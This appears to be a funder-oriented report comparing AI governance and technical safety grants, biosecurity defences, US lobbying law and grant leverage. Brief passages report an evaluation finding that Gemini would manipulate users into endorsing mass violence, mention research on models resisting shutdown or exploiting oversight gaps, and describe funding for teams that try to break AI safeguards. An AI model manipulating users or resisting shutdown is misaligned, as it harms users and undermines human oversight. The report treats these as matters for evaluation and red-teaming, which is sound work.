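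The organisation could also name policies it considered valuable, whereas in 2020 it had no concrete list of goals. One was an "if-then" commitment, in which a company promises specific safeguards if a model reaches a specific level of ability. Others were proposals to require large developers to follow safety and security practices, including California's SB 53. By July 2026 it wanted to do enough American policy work to need a separate team. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, would take over most of that work from Muehlhauser.

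These changes reduced the uncertainty but didn't remove it. Berger and Oehlsen remained sceptical of AI regulation that doesn't address the worst risks. The 2020 account also didn't discuss the danger of a backlash like the one in 2024. Berger thought the original version of the vetoed California bill had mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents, and he wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped. If they had, a failed campaign for a good rule can do harm, and funders should estimate that harm as well as the effect of success.

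### Where the money went

Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical AI safety grants between 2024 and 2025. In March 2025, Berger said the organisation had been spending too slowly, mainly because it had struggled to hire qualified senior staff and had been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants.

Berger thought the second reason had become outdated before his colleagues noticed. Progress in AI had made the risks more urgent, but it had also made technical research more productive. When models were weak, researchers could do little more than argue about whether a future system would resist being shut down or exploit gaps in human oversight. With stronger models, they could look for early signs of such behaviour and test remedies.

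Favaloro, who took over the technical grants in late 2024, reported that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent technical projects ready for funding. The 2025 call for research was partly an experiment to measure demand. It listed 21 research areas, planned to spend about $40 million in five months and offered grants from $50,000 to $5 million. The response helped raise the year's total far above that plan, so the earlier shortage may have been partly due to the lack of an open invitation.

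Coefficient Giving's governance team moved over $140 million in 2025, nearly as much as its technical team. The governance figure comes from a 2026 job advertisement, *Grantmakers & Senior Generalists, Global Catastrophic Risks*. The table adds the broader totals from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A dash means the organisation does not seem to have published a figure.

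| Coefficient Giving's category | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | — |
| AI governance and policy | — | Over $140 million | — |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building together | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |

Without a governance figure for 2024, nobody outside the organisation can be certain whether governance or technical research grew faster. Excluding technical grants, the total in the last row rose from $122 million to $194 million, or by about 60%, while technical grants grew by about 240%. If that row includes governance, governance and field-building together grew much more slowly than technical research. But the category's name doesn't mention governance, so the row may not be evidence of how governance funding grew.

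Some of the largest grants of 2026 funded technical research. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research under Geoffrey Irving, which is more than the published figure for all of Coefficient Giving's governance work in 2025. Coefficient Giving also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. In governance, it expected each new American policy grantmaker to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year.

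A funder shouldn't copy this split assuming it reflects a careful comparison of the two fields. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that when his organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have granted usually sit unspent for another year. The total for each field therefore depends partly on whether its team managed to hire.

The OpenAI Foundation describes its programme in terms that seem to favour governance. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good future depended mainly on technical alignment, but that the foundation now sees alignment as "only one part of the puzzle". He compares AI with electricity, which became safe partly through independent testing laboratories and a national electrical code.

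Yet most of the work he proposes is technical. To prevent engineered pandemics, the foundation wants better outbreak detection, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and new medical treatments, along with tighter control over dangerous materials. Its cybersecurity money will help organisations that can't afford strong defences. Its plans for AI models include alignment research, independent evaluators and public systems for verifying that companies use models safely. Its work on young people will begin with research on how AI affects them, which could later inform safety standards.

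Zaremba mentions industry coordination and standards, but he doesn't propose funding campaigns for new laws or negotiations between governments. The foundation has broadened its work mainly by moving from making AI models safer to making the rest of society more resilient. A donor who wants work on AI legislation to be funded has reason not to rely on the foundation, especially since it controls a company that such laws would bind.

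### Grants that are both technical and political

The division between governance and technical research is least useful for model evaluations, which are systematic tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful views. It found that Google's Gemini refused direct requests to endorse mass violence but would manipulate users into endorsing it. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests for manipulation and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

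FAR.AI needed technical skill to build that test, and the result led a company to change its product without any new law. Founders Pledge has since funded FAR.AI to develop tests that the EU AI Office can use for enforcement. In 2024 Open Philanthropy's technical team spent roughly $25 million, about half its annual budget, on better tests of AI agents' abilities. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic already use some of these tests. That money appears in the accounts as technical research, although much of its value depends on what officials and companies do with the results.

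Developing verification technology is also both technical and governance work. If two governments agree to limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, each will want proof that the other is complying, but neither will want foreign inspectors to see its secrets. Features built into computer chips, or devices attached to them, might be able to report how much computing a data centre has done without revealing what it was for. This technology would be of little use without an agreement, but governments may refuse to sign an agreement they can't check.

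Coefficient Giving counts this work as governance, and Muehlhauser includes it among the projects that need new organisations. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also supports both halves. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists controls built into AI hardware among his priorities, along with liability laws, certificates for data centres and limits on the speed of development.

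Security standards are the third example. A thief who copies the files that contain a trained model can run it without the developer's safeguards. Protecting those files requires engineering, and a standard specifies how much protection companies need. Coefficient Giving has funded both kinds of work, including tests of how well AI systems can hack and the RAND research centre that wrote *Securing Model Weights*.

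Security also shows what can go wrong when a funder organises its staff by field. Berger admitted in 2025 that nobody at Open Philanthropy had clearly been in charge of AI information security in recent years, although the organisation had recognised its importance early. He blamed slow hiring. The division between the technical and policy teams probably contributed too, since each could reasonably expect the other to handle the subject. In 2026 the governance team advertised for a specialist.

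Some funders and grantees now combine technical and governance work. Berger and Oehlsen sort their AI grants by purpose: seeing what new systems can do, preventing the worst outcomes, and training people and building institutions. Each group includes technical and political work. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance invited technical projects alongside work on law and international coordination, with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI announced plans to expand its technical team from 15 researchers to more than 30 and start a division that turns technical findings into policy proposals.

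### Choosing the next grant

Governance is the better use of the next grant when a good safety method exists but important developers aren't using it. The funder should be able to name the specific change it wants, because it can't estimate the grant's value without one. It should also be able to explain why the change would still help if officials weakened the details or another party took power, and it needs some reason to think that a failed campaign wouldn't leave the cause worse off.

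Timing can strengthen the case for funding governance. A think tank that receives money six months before a government writes a regulation can influence the text, but the same money given a year later may only pay for criticism of it. A donor may also find unusually good governance grants among the conservative policy groups that Good Ventures declines to fund.

Technical research is the better choice when a proposed rule would require companies to do something that nobody yet knows how to do or measure. It is also safer when well-informed people disagree about whether the rule would help. The best candidates are projects that companies are unlikely to pay for or publish themselves, such as research on systems much more capable than today's. A foundation without technical staff may need to rely on another funder's experts to judge proposals, since even Open Philanthropy struggled to hire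 its own.

The size of a funder's budget also matters. An extra $1 million would add 0.6% to Resolution's grant, but it would have nearly doubled the roughly $1.2 million that Founders Pledge directed to its five AI grants in the first half of 2026. About two-thirds of that money paid for better evaluations. A small funder is more likely to make a difference where a few hundred thousand dollars can decide whether a project happens, though the comparison doesn't prove that the smaller grants do more good.

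When a regulator has legal powers and a deadline but no adequate test, a foundation can pay for one and meet the conditions for funding both governance and technical research. If the foundation doesn't know which method would work or which rule would help, it can do what Open Philanthropy did in 2020 and pay to train people and study the options, while holding back money for advocacy until it is confident in a goal.

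## Biotechnology: paying for rules or for physical defences

A funder that prefers governance work in AI may prefer equipment in biosecurity, because partial coverage weakens rules more than it weakens equipment. Suppose ten companies sell synthetic DNA and nine check who is buying. A buyer with bad intentions can go to the tenth, so the checks may stop only people who give up easily. But if nine in ten essential workers have good respirators, most of them are still much safer.

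The number of people who could cause the harm also matters. A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a government can identify and regulate them. A dangerous germ could come from any of many laboratories, but a respirator filters it out whatever its source. Respirators have no obvious equivalent for AI. They are also unlikely to make matters worse, so funding them raises little of the doubt about whether a grant would help or harm that made Open Philanthropy cautious about AI policy.

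Rules can prevent an outbreak, while most equipment only limits the damage. Campaigning for a law also costs much less than buying masks for a whole country. Rules are most promising where few people could create the danger and few would want to.

| Option | Who else pays | What a grant adds | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | DNA companies | Better tools, advocacy for a law | Suppliers that don't screen |
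| Oversight of high-risk research | Governments, universities | Policy proposals, talks among scientists | Private or foreign laboratories outside the rules |
| Early-warning monitoring | Governments, mostly for known diseases | Proof that monitoring for unknown germs works | Slow results, or no response to a warning |
| Respirators | Few buyers outside hospitals and industry | Cheaper designs, first stockpiles | Workers who can't get them in time or won't wear them |
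| Cleaner indoor air | Building owners; a few governments, for shelters | Tests of what works in an emergency | Methods that work only in a laboratory |
| Rapid medical countermeasures | Governments, drug companies, large health funders | Early research on general-purpose treatments | A germ that spreads faster than factories can respond |

### Screening and oversight

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how DNA companies like his own screen orders by comparing them with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, they look into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill it. They do this voluntarily and at their own expense, so a company that skips the checks can win business from one that doesn't. Gammack wants Congress to make screening compulsory. He has a commercial interest in a law that would bind his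 less careful rivals, but his account of the incentives is convincing.

The US government has designed a DNA screening system that covers the science it funds but not other buyers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. The federal standard was due to change on 13 October 2026, from checking whether a sequence resembles a listed danger to checking what it does. That should help with AI-designed sequences that look unfamiliar. But eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised companies.

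A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A foundation can pay for policy research and better screening tools, which a single DNA company has little reason to provide for its competitors. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks American requirements could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States. Hopkins lists several obstacles, including deadlock in Congress and the risk that the industry will shape the rules to suit itself.

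Governments and universities do most of the oversight of high-risk research. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which includes experiments likely to make a germ more harmful or more easily spread. Institutions that break the rules can lose eligibility for federal money for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would impede work on infectious disease, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported. The policy replaced one from 2024, so a donor who had spent years helping shape the earlier rules would have seen them last about two years.

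The ban doesn't cover privately funded research, although officials will consider extending it. Private funders can close part of that gap. NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices* describes the Bio Funders Compact, in which research funders commit to weighing safety and security before they award a grant. Joining costs little. The first three signatories, in June 2024, already specialised in epidemics or health security, so the compact will achieve more if it attracts funders outside those fields.

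### The four-part plan

Snyder-Beattie of Coefficient Giving argues for physical defences in *The four pillars* (2025). A government that prepares a separate vaccine for each known threat will miss unknown ones, and a determined attacker can look for those gaps. But every germ has to enter a body before it can do harm, and one that causes a catastrophe has to spread widely and make people ill. Barriers and monitoring can therefore work against germs nobody has seen before, which is why funders call them pathogen-agnostic defences.

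The first part is protective equipment, and Snyder-Beattie concentrates on respirators because people can boil water and wash surfaces but have to breathe the air around them. A typical elastomeric respirator lets through less than 1% of particles, costs under $50, works for six months without a new filter and lasts over ten years in storage. If two people each wear one that filters both inhaled and exhaled air, the exposure between them falls by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000.

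Studies suggest that between 12 million and 45 million Americans would have to leave home during a catastrophe to keep power, water and hospitals running. Snyder-Beattie's target is a stockpile of 30 million respirators by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million, or under $17 each. At $50 each, the stockpile would cost $1.5 billion. Some overseas manufacturers say they can make a respirator for less than $5, and a small grant to test that claim could be very valuable.

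The second part is "biohardening", which means making buildings resistant to contamination. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for their citizens, but these would protect only about 0.2% of the world's population. Cheaper possibilities include air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, disinfectant vapours and instructions for adapting a home with household materials. Snyder-Beattie wants a randomly chosen group of people to be able to adapt a building within two weeks and cut the germs inside by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. He thinks $5 million to $10 million a year could achieve this if it is possible. The methods are still speculative, so grants at this stage mainly pay for tests, which are also useful when they rule out a bad method.

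Monitoring is the third part, and it matters most for a germ that spreads for a long time before people fall ill, since nobody would know to put on a mask. Snyder-Beattie wants a system that detects any new germ by the time it has infected 0.1% of people. Going from 0.1% to 100% takes ten doublings, so if infections double every three days, that would leave about a month before almost everyone had caught it. He estimates that a first system would cost less than $100 million a year.

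The fourth part is medical treatments and vaccines that scientists can develop quickly once they identify the germ. These already have large backers, including the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which wants vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a threat. If infections doubled every three days from a single case without slowing, they would reach 8 billion people in about 99 days. Real outbreaks slow down sooner, but they can still spread so fast that masks and clean air have to limit infections until a vaccine is ready.

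Snyder-Beattie estimates that the first three parts would cost less than $1 billion. His team thinks the plan could cut the risk of extinction from biological catastrophes by at least half, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. That is far more optimistic than the model he published with Millett, in which spending $250 billion removed 1% of the risk. Even if the fourth part added several billion dollars, the plan would remove thousands of times more risk per dollar under the new estimate. Neither figure was measured, so a funder should check whether its decision would still hold if the plan cut the risk by much less than half.

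The plan could fail in several ways. Officials might store the masks where workers can't collect them within a day, or nobody might act on a warning. Workers also need clean places to take the masks off, eat and sleep, which would be hard to provide if the germ survived in soil and dust. RAND (2025) examined how the United States could keep critical functions running in several severe scenarios, including one outbreak too fast for medical countermeasures and another too hard to spot with existing detection systems. A stockpile or a monitoring system alone would therefore leave a serious gap.

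Governments would have to buy most of the equipment, so physical defences also depend on policy. Project BioShield, an American fund for medical countermeasures, can use its reserve only against threats that officials have formally designated. rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* proposes that Congress remove that restriction because it excludes defences meant to work against any germ. A grant to promote this change would fund governance work aimed at getting the equipment bought.

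### What Coefficient Giving funds

Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* reports more than 140 grants worth over $260 million since the programme began, five years before COVID-19. The organisation expected to give more than $100 million in 2026. At that rate, it could need up to ten years to pay for the first three parts of the plan, even if it funded nothing else in biosecurity. The plan therefore depends on governments or other donors.

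In its 2026 call for proposals, which closed on 11 May, Coefficient Giving asked for work in four categories:

- **Suppressing transmission:** respirators, air filters and disinfectant vapours.
- **Safeguards and governance for risky technology:** DNA screening, tests of AI models and ways to detect their misuse.
- **Policy and advocacy:** laws on DNA screening, government stockpiles and rules for mirror bacteria.
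- **Field-building:** fellowships, events and help for new organisations.

Only the first category is mainly about equipment. The organisation's past grants are similarly mixed. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged “Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness”* lists $6.53 million in late 2024 for fellowships and policy work at the Council on Strategic Risks and $4.6 million in early 2025 for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. In February 2025, a monitoring project received $3.43 million and a study of ultraviolet light received about $755,000.

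Surprisingly, the call departs from the four-part plan by listing pathogen-agnostic detection, ultraviolet light and rapid medical countermeasures as outside the team's core priorities. Coefficient Giving warns that proposals for them are much less likely to be funded, but doesn't explain why. Other funders shouldn't take this as evidence that the work is weak, because the plan still depends on it. For a donor with relevant expertise, these areas may offer some of the best opportunities.

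The application was limited to 500 words. The team said it wanted to spend more and faster, and Coefficient Giving noted in its announcement that people with exciting proposals are often too slow to ask for money. It especially encouraged applicants who would judge themselves by a concrete real-world result. Such a result is easier to define for a respirator stockpile than for a policy change.

### Mirror bacteria

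Mirror bacteria provide the strongest recent argument for paying for restraint. Their molecules would be mirror images of natural ones, so scientists fear that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise them.

James Smith's *Opening remarks* (2025) at a National Academies workshop cite articles in the journal *Science* in 1992 and in *Wired* in 2010 that warned mirror cells could be dangerous. Yet when the US National Science Foundation brought 80 or 90 synthetic biology specialists together in 2018, none of them objected to making the cells, as John Glass, who was there, recalls in DeMarco's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. Several groups then received money to start the work.

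With partial support from Open Philanthropy, Smith coordinated a working group with Glass and the biologist Jack Szostak to look more closely at mirror life. On 12 December 2024 its members published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. They asked scientists to pause work towards mirror life and funders to commit not to fund it, according to AAI (2025), an association of immunologists. Several members had previously hoped to create such organisms themselves, which made their warning harder to dismiss.

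The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which Smith directs, continues the work. The forum post *Technical report on mirror bacteria* lists its backers as Open Philanthropy, the Sloan, Packard, and Gordon and Betty Moore foundations, and Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison. Sloan's 2024 grant supported a series of discussions led by scientists (Sloan Foundation, *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund*).

Official bodies responded fairly quickly. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes a warning from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers in March 2026 and a call for a global moratorium from UNESCO's bioethics committee. The July 2026 US policy on high-risk research also bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. But there is no binding worldwide ban, and many of the restrictions don't cover privately funded work.

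It's hard to prove that philanthropy caused this, since scientists might eventually have examined the danger without it. But the warning had been in print for 32 years before anyone published a full assessment, and at least one public funder had been supporting work in the opposite direction.

Restraint also meant giving up unusually little. Smith told 80,000 Hours that the foreseeable benefits of mirror life are minor and that he expects little commercial pressure to create it. The researchers who warned about mirror life in 2024 thought the technology was at least a decade away. Much of their case is extrapolation, and nobody can confirm the worst fears without creating the organism, but if they are wrong, humanity has given up very little. Restraint would meet far more resistance in advanced AI, which already offers large profits and benefits.

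The next steps will be harder. Smith would consider the problem basically solved if scientists shared a strong norm against creating mirror life, regulators controlled the technologies that lead towards it, and governments worked to keep it from terrorists, as they do with nuclear weapons. The norm is forming, but some of those technologies could also produce useful medicines, and scientists disagree about how far the research should go. Smith estimated that only about ten people were working on the problem full-time, so one more policy specialist could make a large difference.

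### Two other approaches

Ruhl's guide for Founders Pledge starts from severity because the worst biological catastrophes would be disproportionately worse than ordinary pandemics. Ruhl advises donors to hedge against cases in which the usual safeguards have failed, which favours defences that work against any germ. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND and a former White House official, told him in 2023 that policymakers were tired of hearing about the pandemic and of paying for it. That makes government funding harder to win and increases the importance of private donations.

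The OpenAI Foundation reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Zaremba writes that the foundation will give priority to pathogen-agnostic work because people could misuse AI to create many kinds of biological threat. Both a Founders Pledge donor and the OpenAI Foundation might fund a respirator stockpile, the donor because the worst pandemics would be so deadly and the foundation because AI makes them more likely.

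Three funders favour similar defences, but their judgments aren't independent. Snyder-Beattie wrote an external review of Ruhl's guide, and Ruhl now works on Snyder-Beattie's team at Coefficient Giving.

The OpenAI Foundation's best documented biosecurity grant is $17.2 million for SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for unfamiliar genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* explains that Coefficient Giving and others paid to build the system, which takes 14 days to turn a sample into a usable result. The new grant should cut that to three days within a year. If infections double every three days, a warning that comes 11 days earlier would come when about one-thirteenth as many people are infected.

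Most of that improvement will come from better transport, automation and data handling, with little new research. SecureBio had also been running its laboratory well below capacity because it couldn't afford the supplies. Its case shows what a large second funder can add after another has paid for the early development. Protecting a whole country would need far more money, and SecureBio hopes its results will show governments and other donors what a full system would cost.

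### How AI changes the choice

The evidence on how much AI already helps novices is mixed, but funders must also consider what later models will do. If more people gain the ability to cause an outbreak, controls on who can buy materials become harder to maintain. The Hoover Institution argues that strategies can no longer rely only on limiting access to powerful tools. That strengthens the case for physical defences.

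AI also creates new places to apply rules, because a few companies run the most capable models and can refuse dangerous requests or check who is asking. In its call, Coefficient Giving therefore asks for independent teams to try to break those safeguards, and for tests credible enough to make companies or governments act on a bad result. It also wants to know how quickly openly available models are catching up, because anyone can run them without a company's checks.

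Defenders can use AI as well. OpenAI sponsors access to a life-sciences model for teams building biodefence tools (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). CEPI is using the model to develop vaccines faster, including against Ebola, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*. In October 2026 the British government put £100 million into an AI biosecurity laboratory. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits and access to models. A funder estimating how crowded the field is shouldn't count those credits as £200 million in cash, since they can't pay for respirators or biologists' salaries.

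Funders disagree on whether this work belongs in an AI budget or a biosecurity budget. Coefficient Giving pays for much of it through its biosecurity team, although Good Ventures' biosecurity list includes a $2.17 million grant classified under AI risk. The OpenAI Foundation puts all its biosecurity work, including protective equipment, under AI resilience. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies helped set up, supported the virology test that AI models later passed, as Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes.

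I would assign each grant to the team with the expertise to judge it. Biosecurity staff should handle grants for respirators, even if AI is the reason for buying them, because the hard questions are about filters, fit and delivery. Judging safeguards inside an AI model takes both an AI specialist and a biologist, but one team should hold the budget. Otherwise each team may leave the work to the other, as seems to have happened with AI information security at Open Philanthropy.

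### When publicity is dangerous

Biosecurity funders face the unusual constraint of information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm. A grant report that explains why a certain germ is frightening might give an attacker the idea of using it. The hazard can come from research, a publicity campaign or the funder's own call for proposals.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the reasoning behind a risk estimate, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament got little useful debate about engineered pathogens for this reason. One commenter on the mirror bacteria post argued that the field had long seemed "cloaked in secrecy", which made it hard for outsiders to judge the danger or feel any urgency. Mirror bacteria gave people a serious example they could discuss in public. Publication made sense in that case partly because the technology was still far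 off and the authors needed many scientists and funders to agree to stop. The same openness might be reckless for a danger that someone could create next month.

Ruhl's guide includes a checklist to help grantmakers screen for information hazards and for security dilemmas, in which one country's defensive work looks threatening to another. He also points out that pathogen-agnostic defences are easier to discuss safely. An engineer can publish a design for a better respirator seal without describing any germ, so others can test and copy it. Researchers working on a vaccine for one especially dangerous germ may not be able to share their work as openly.

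Open data raises a milder version of the same question. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets, about seven times the SecureBio grant. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) says the foundation will make the datasets broadly available to researchers. One project will help predict how the body absorbs drugs, which seems to carry little risk. But Coefficient Giving wants research on whether a lack of certain biological datasets is what limits the dangerous abilities of AI models. If so, a funder should know which datasets those are before paying to release them.

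Before making a grant, a funder can ask how the applicant will handle sensitive information. Applicants can leave sensitive details out of the first proposal and discuss them later with a qualified reviewer. The grant agreement can specify who will decide what to publish, and the budget can include the cost of that review. The reviewer should not benefit from publication, because a scientist with an exciting result has an incentive to think it's safe to share.

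## Making a governance grant and judging whether it worked

A governance grant pays one group, such as researchers or campaigners, in the hope of changing a decision made by another group, usually officials or company managers. Tests of AI models, talks between nuclear rivals and laws on DNA screening all depend on people the funder doesn't pay. Before making the grant, a funder should be able to describe each step between the payment and the decision it is meant to change.

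### From money to a changed decision

| Type of grant | How the money could change a decision | Where the chain often breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy research | Researchers develop a proposal. An official who needs one puts it into a law, rule or budget. | No one in power wants a proposal. |
| Fellowships in government | The grant pays an expert to work in an office that lacks one. The expert's advice changes what the office does. | The office gives the fellow routine work, or would have hired someone as good. |
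| Standards and evaluation bodies | Engineers write a test or standard. A regulator or company adopts it and changes a product that fails. | Nobody acts on a bad result. |
| Unofficial diplomacy | Well-connected people from rival countries learn what the other side would accept. They brief their governments, which change position. | The participants can't reach their leaders. |
| Public advocacy | Campaigners win public support and press coverage. Politicians decide that inaction would cost them votes. | The campaign provokes stronger opposition. |

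If each of four steps in a chain has an even chance of working, the whole chain works only about 6% of the time. Some grants add a further step. In 2026 Founders Pledge gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that coordinates about 130 organisations working on AI and biosecurity policy. When Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, dozens of such groups each tracked the news and prepared their own response, and their public messages sometimes contradicted each other. Better coordination could fix that, but officials would still have to listen to the groups.

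Fellowships can take decades to produce results. Bonnie Jenkins did research at Harvard with MacArthur money and later became the US State Department's under secretary for arms control, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. Most fellows never reach such a post, and someone as able as Jenkins might have reached it without the grant.

Unofficial diplomacy can show that something is possible before governments are ready to try it. In the 1980s MacArthur paid for American scientists and environmentalists to board a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles and take measurements with their Soviet counterparts. John Holdren, a MacArthur board member who later became President Obama's science adviser, called the trip a landmark in weapons monitoring and doubted that anyone else would have funded it.

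### What US law allows

American tax law limits which of these steps a donor can pay for, depending on where the money comes from. A private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or company, while a public charity has broader support. A 501(c)(4), named for its section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that promotes social welfare. It has more freedom to take part in politics, but donors can't deduct gifts to it as charitable contributions.

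| Source of money | Lobbying for or against legislation | Election campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Almost never | No |
| Public charity | Up to a limit | No |
| 501(c)(4) organisation | No limit, if it serves the organisation's purpose | Some, if it isn't the main activity |
| A person's own money | No limit | Yes, with caps on gifts to candidates and parties |

A private foundation that spends money on lobbying owes a tax of 20% of the amount, and a further 100% if it doesn't correct the mistake. The IRS's *Lobbying activity of section 501(c)(3) private foundations* describes the tax as heavy enough to work as a general ban. Under the U.S. Code's *Section 4945*, a manager who knowingly approves the spending can owe up to $10,000, and one who refuses to help correct it can owe up to $20,000 more. Lewis Rice's *Tax Court Addresses Penalties on Lobbying by Private Foundations*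 (2016) describes a case in which the court upheld taxes on both a foundation and its manager for radio messages about ballot measures.

But much policy work doesn't count as lobbying. The IRS's *Taxable expenditures* explains that a foundation may pay for discussion of a broad problem, even with legislators considering a bill on the subject, as long as it doesn't address the merits of a specific proposal. A foundation could therefore fund a briefing for Congress on how thieves might steal AI models, but not an advertisement urging senators to pass a particular security bill. A separate exception covers nonpartisan analysis, study and research, which may even reach a conclusion about a bill if it sets out the facts fully and fairly and doesn't directly urge readers to act.

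The tax rules define legislation as action by legislatures and similar bodies, plus public votes such as ballot measures. This definition doesn't include rules that government agencies write. A foundation can therefore pay experts to press a regulator for a stricter AI testing standard, although the experts may have to register as lobbyists under other laws.

A public charity may lobby as long as this isn't a substantial part of its work. Because "substantial" is vague, many charities choose a numerical test instead, the 501(h) election. It allows a charity to spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with total lobbying capped at $1 million a year. A charity that spends $2 million a year could spend up to $250,000 on lobbying. No more than a quarter of that could go to grassroots lobbying, which urges the public to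 contact legislators. The U.S. Code's *Tax on excess expenditures to influence legislation* sets a 25% tax on anything above the limit. Private foundations can't use this test, according to the IRS (1999).

A private foundation can still fund a charity that lobbies. A footnote in ORS Impact's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020), an outside evaluation of MacArthur's last nuclear programme, describes MacArthur's method. The charity submits a budget that separates lobbying from other costs. The foundation then gives no more than the total of the other costs and earmarks none of the grant for lobbying. If a $1 million project includes $200,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $800,000, and the rest has to come from elsewhere.

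A campaign for a DNA screening law might therefore need several kinds of donor. A foundation could pay for a study of which orders escape screening, and a public charity could use money from other sources to ask senators to support a bill. If the vote were close, a 501(c)(4) could spend far more on last-minute lobbying. A foundation that pays for the study should find out early who will pay for the lobbying, because a good proposal may fail without it.

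### Estimating leverage

Suppose a $2 million grant raises the chance of a $1 billion public programme by one percentage point. In expectation, the grant moves 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million of public money, so its estimated leverage is $5 for every dollar granted. The table corrects that figure in three steps, using invented inputs.

| Correction | Assumption | Expected gain | Gain per dollar granted |
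|---|---|---|---|
| None | One percentage point of $1 billion | $10 million | $5.00 |
| Money displaced from other uses | The government's next best use of the money does half as much good | $5 million | $2.50 |
| Credit shared with other funders | The one point is the effect of a $5 million campaign, of which this grant is $2 million | $2 million | $1.00 |
| Chance of making policy worse | One chance in five that the programme does as much harm as it was meant to do good | $1.2 million | $0.60 |

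The last step multiplies the gain by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A grant can still be worth making when the corrected figure is below $1. If a dollar of programme spending does three times as much good as a dollar of the funder's next best grant, $0.60 of programme spending does as much good as $1.80 of that grant.

Sharing credit is the easiest correction to get wrong. If the one percentage point is already what this grant alone adds, given what everyone else is doing, dividing it again would count the other funders twice. If instead the campaign would collapse without this $2 million, the funder could claim the whole point, but it should subtract what the others' $3 million would have achieved elsewhere. The other funders might be able to make the same claim about their own grants, and together the claims would exceed what the campaign achieved. A funder deciding whether to give should ask what would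 change if it gave nothing. When several funders add up their past achievements, they should divide the credit so the shares total no more than 100%.

With all three corrections, the grant has to raise the programme's chances by about 1.7 percentage points to move as much money as it cost, up from 0.2 points without them. But nobody can reliably tell a grant that adds 1.7 points from one that adds 0.2, so the corrections matter less than the initial guess about the grant's effect.

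### The Nunn–Lugar case

The 1991 Nunn–Lugar Act is a good test of whether anyone can estimate leverage even in hindsight, because the people behind it left detailed accounts.

The Carnegie Corporation of New York put about $50 million into its Avoiding Nuclear War programme between 1983 and 1990, roughly half of it for work related to the Soviet Union (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2005). MacArthur gave $5 million over five years to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, starting in 1989. Soskis (2013) writes in *Nunn-Lugar Report* that much of the policy research behind the Nunn-Lugar Act drew on the MacArthur grant. The programme that followed grew from $400 million a year to more than $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

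Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, pieced together these events from memoirs and earlier studies. In August 1991 a coup against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, failed. Senator Nunn met Gorbachev in Moscow soon afterwards and left convinced that the United States had to help keep Soviet weapons under control. He and Congressman Les Aspin proposed a package of humanitarian aid and help dismantling weapons. The White House gave the package little support, many in Congress opposed aid to the Soviet Union, and the two men withdrew it around 13 November.

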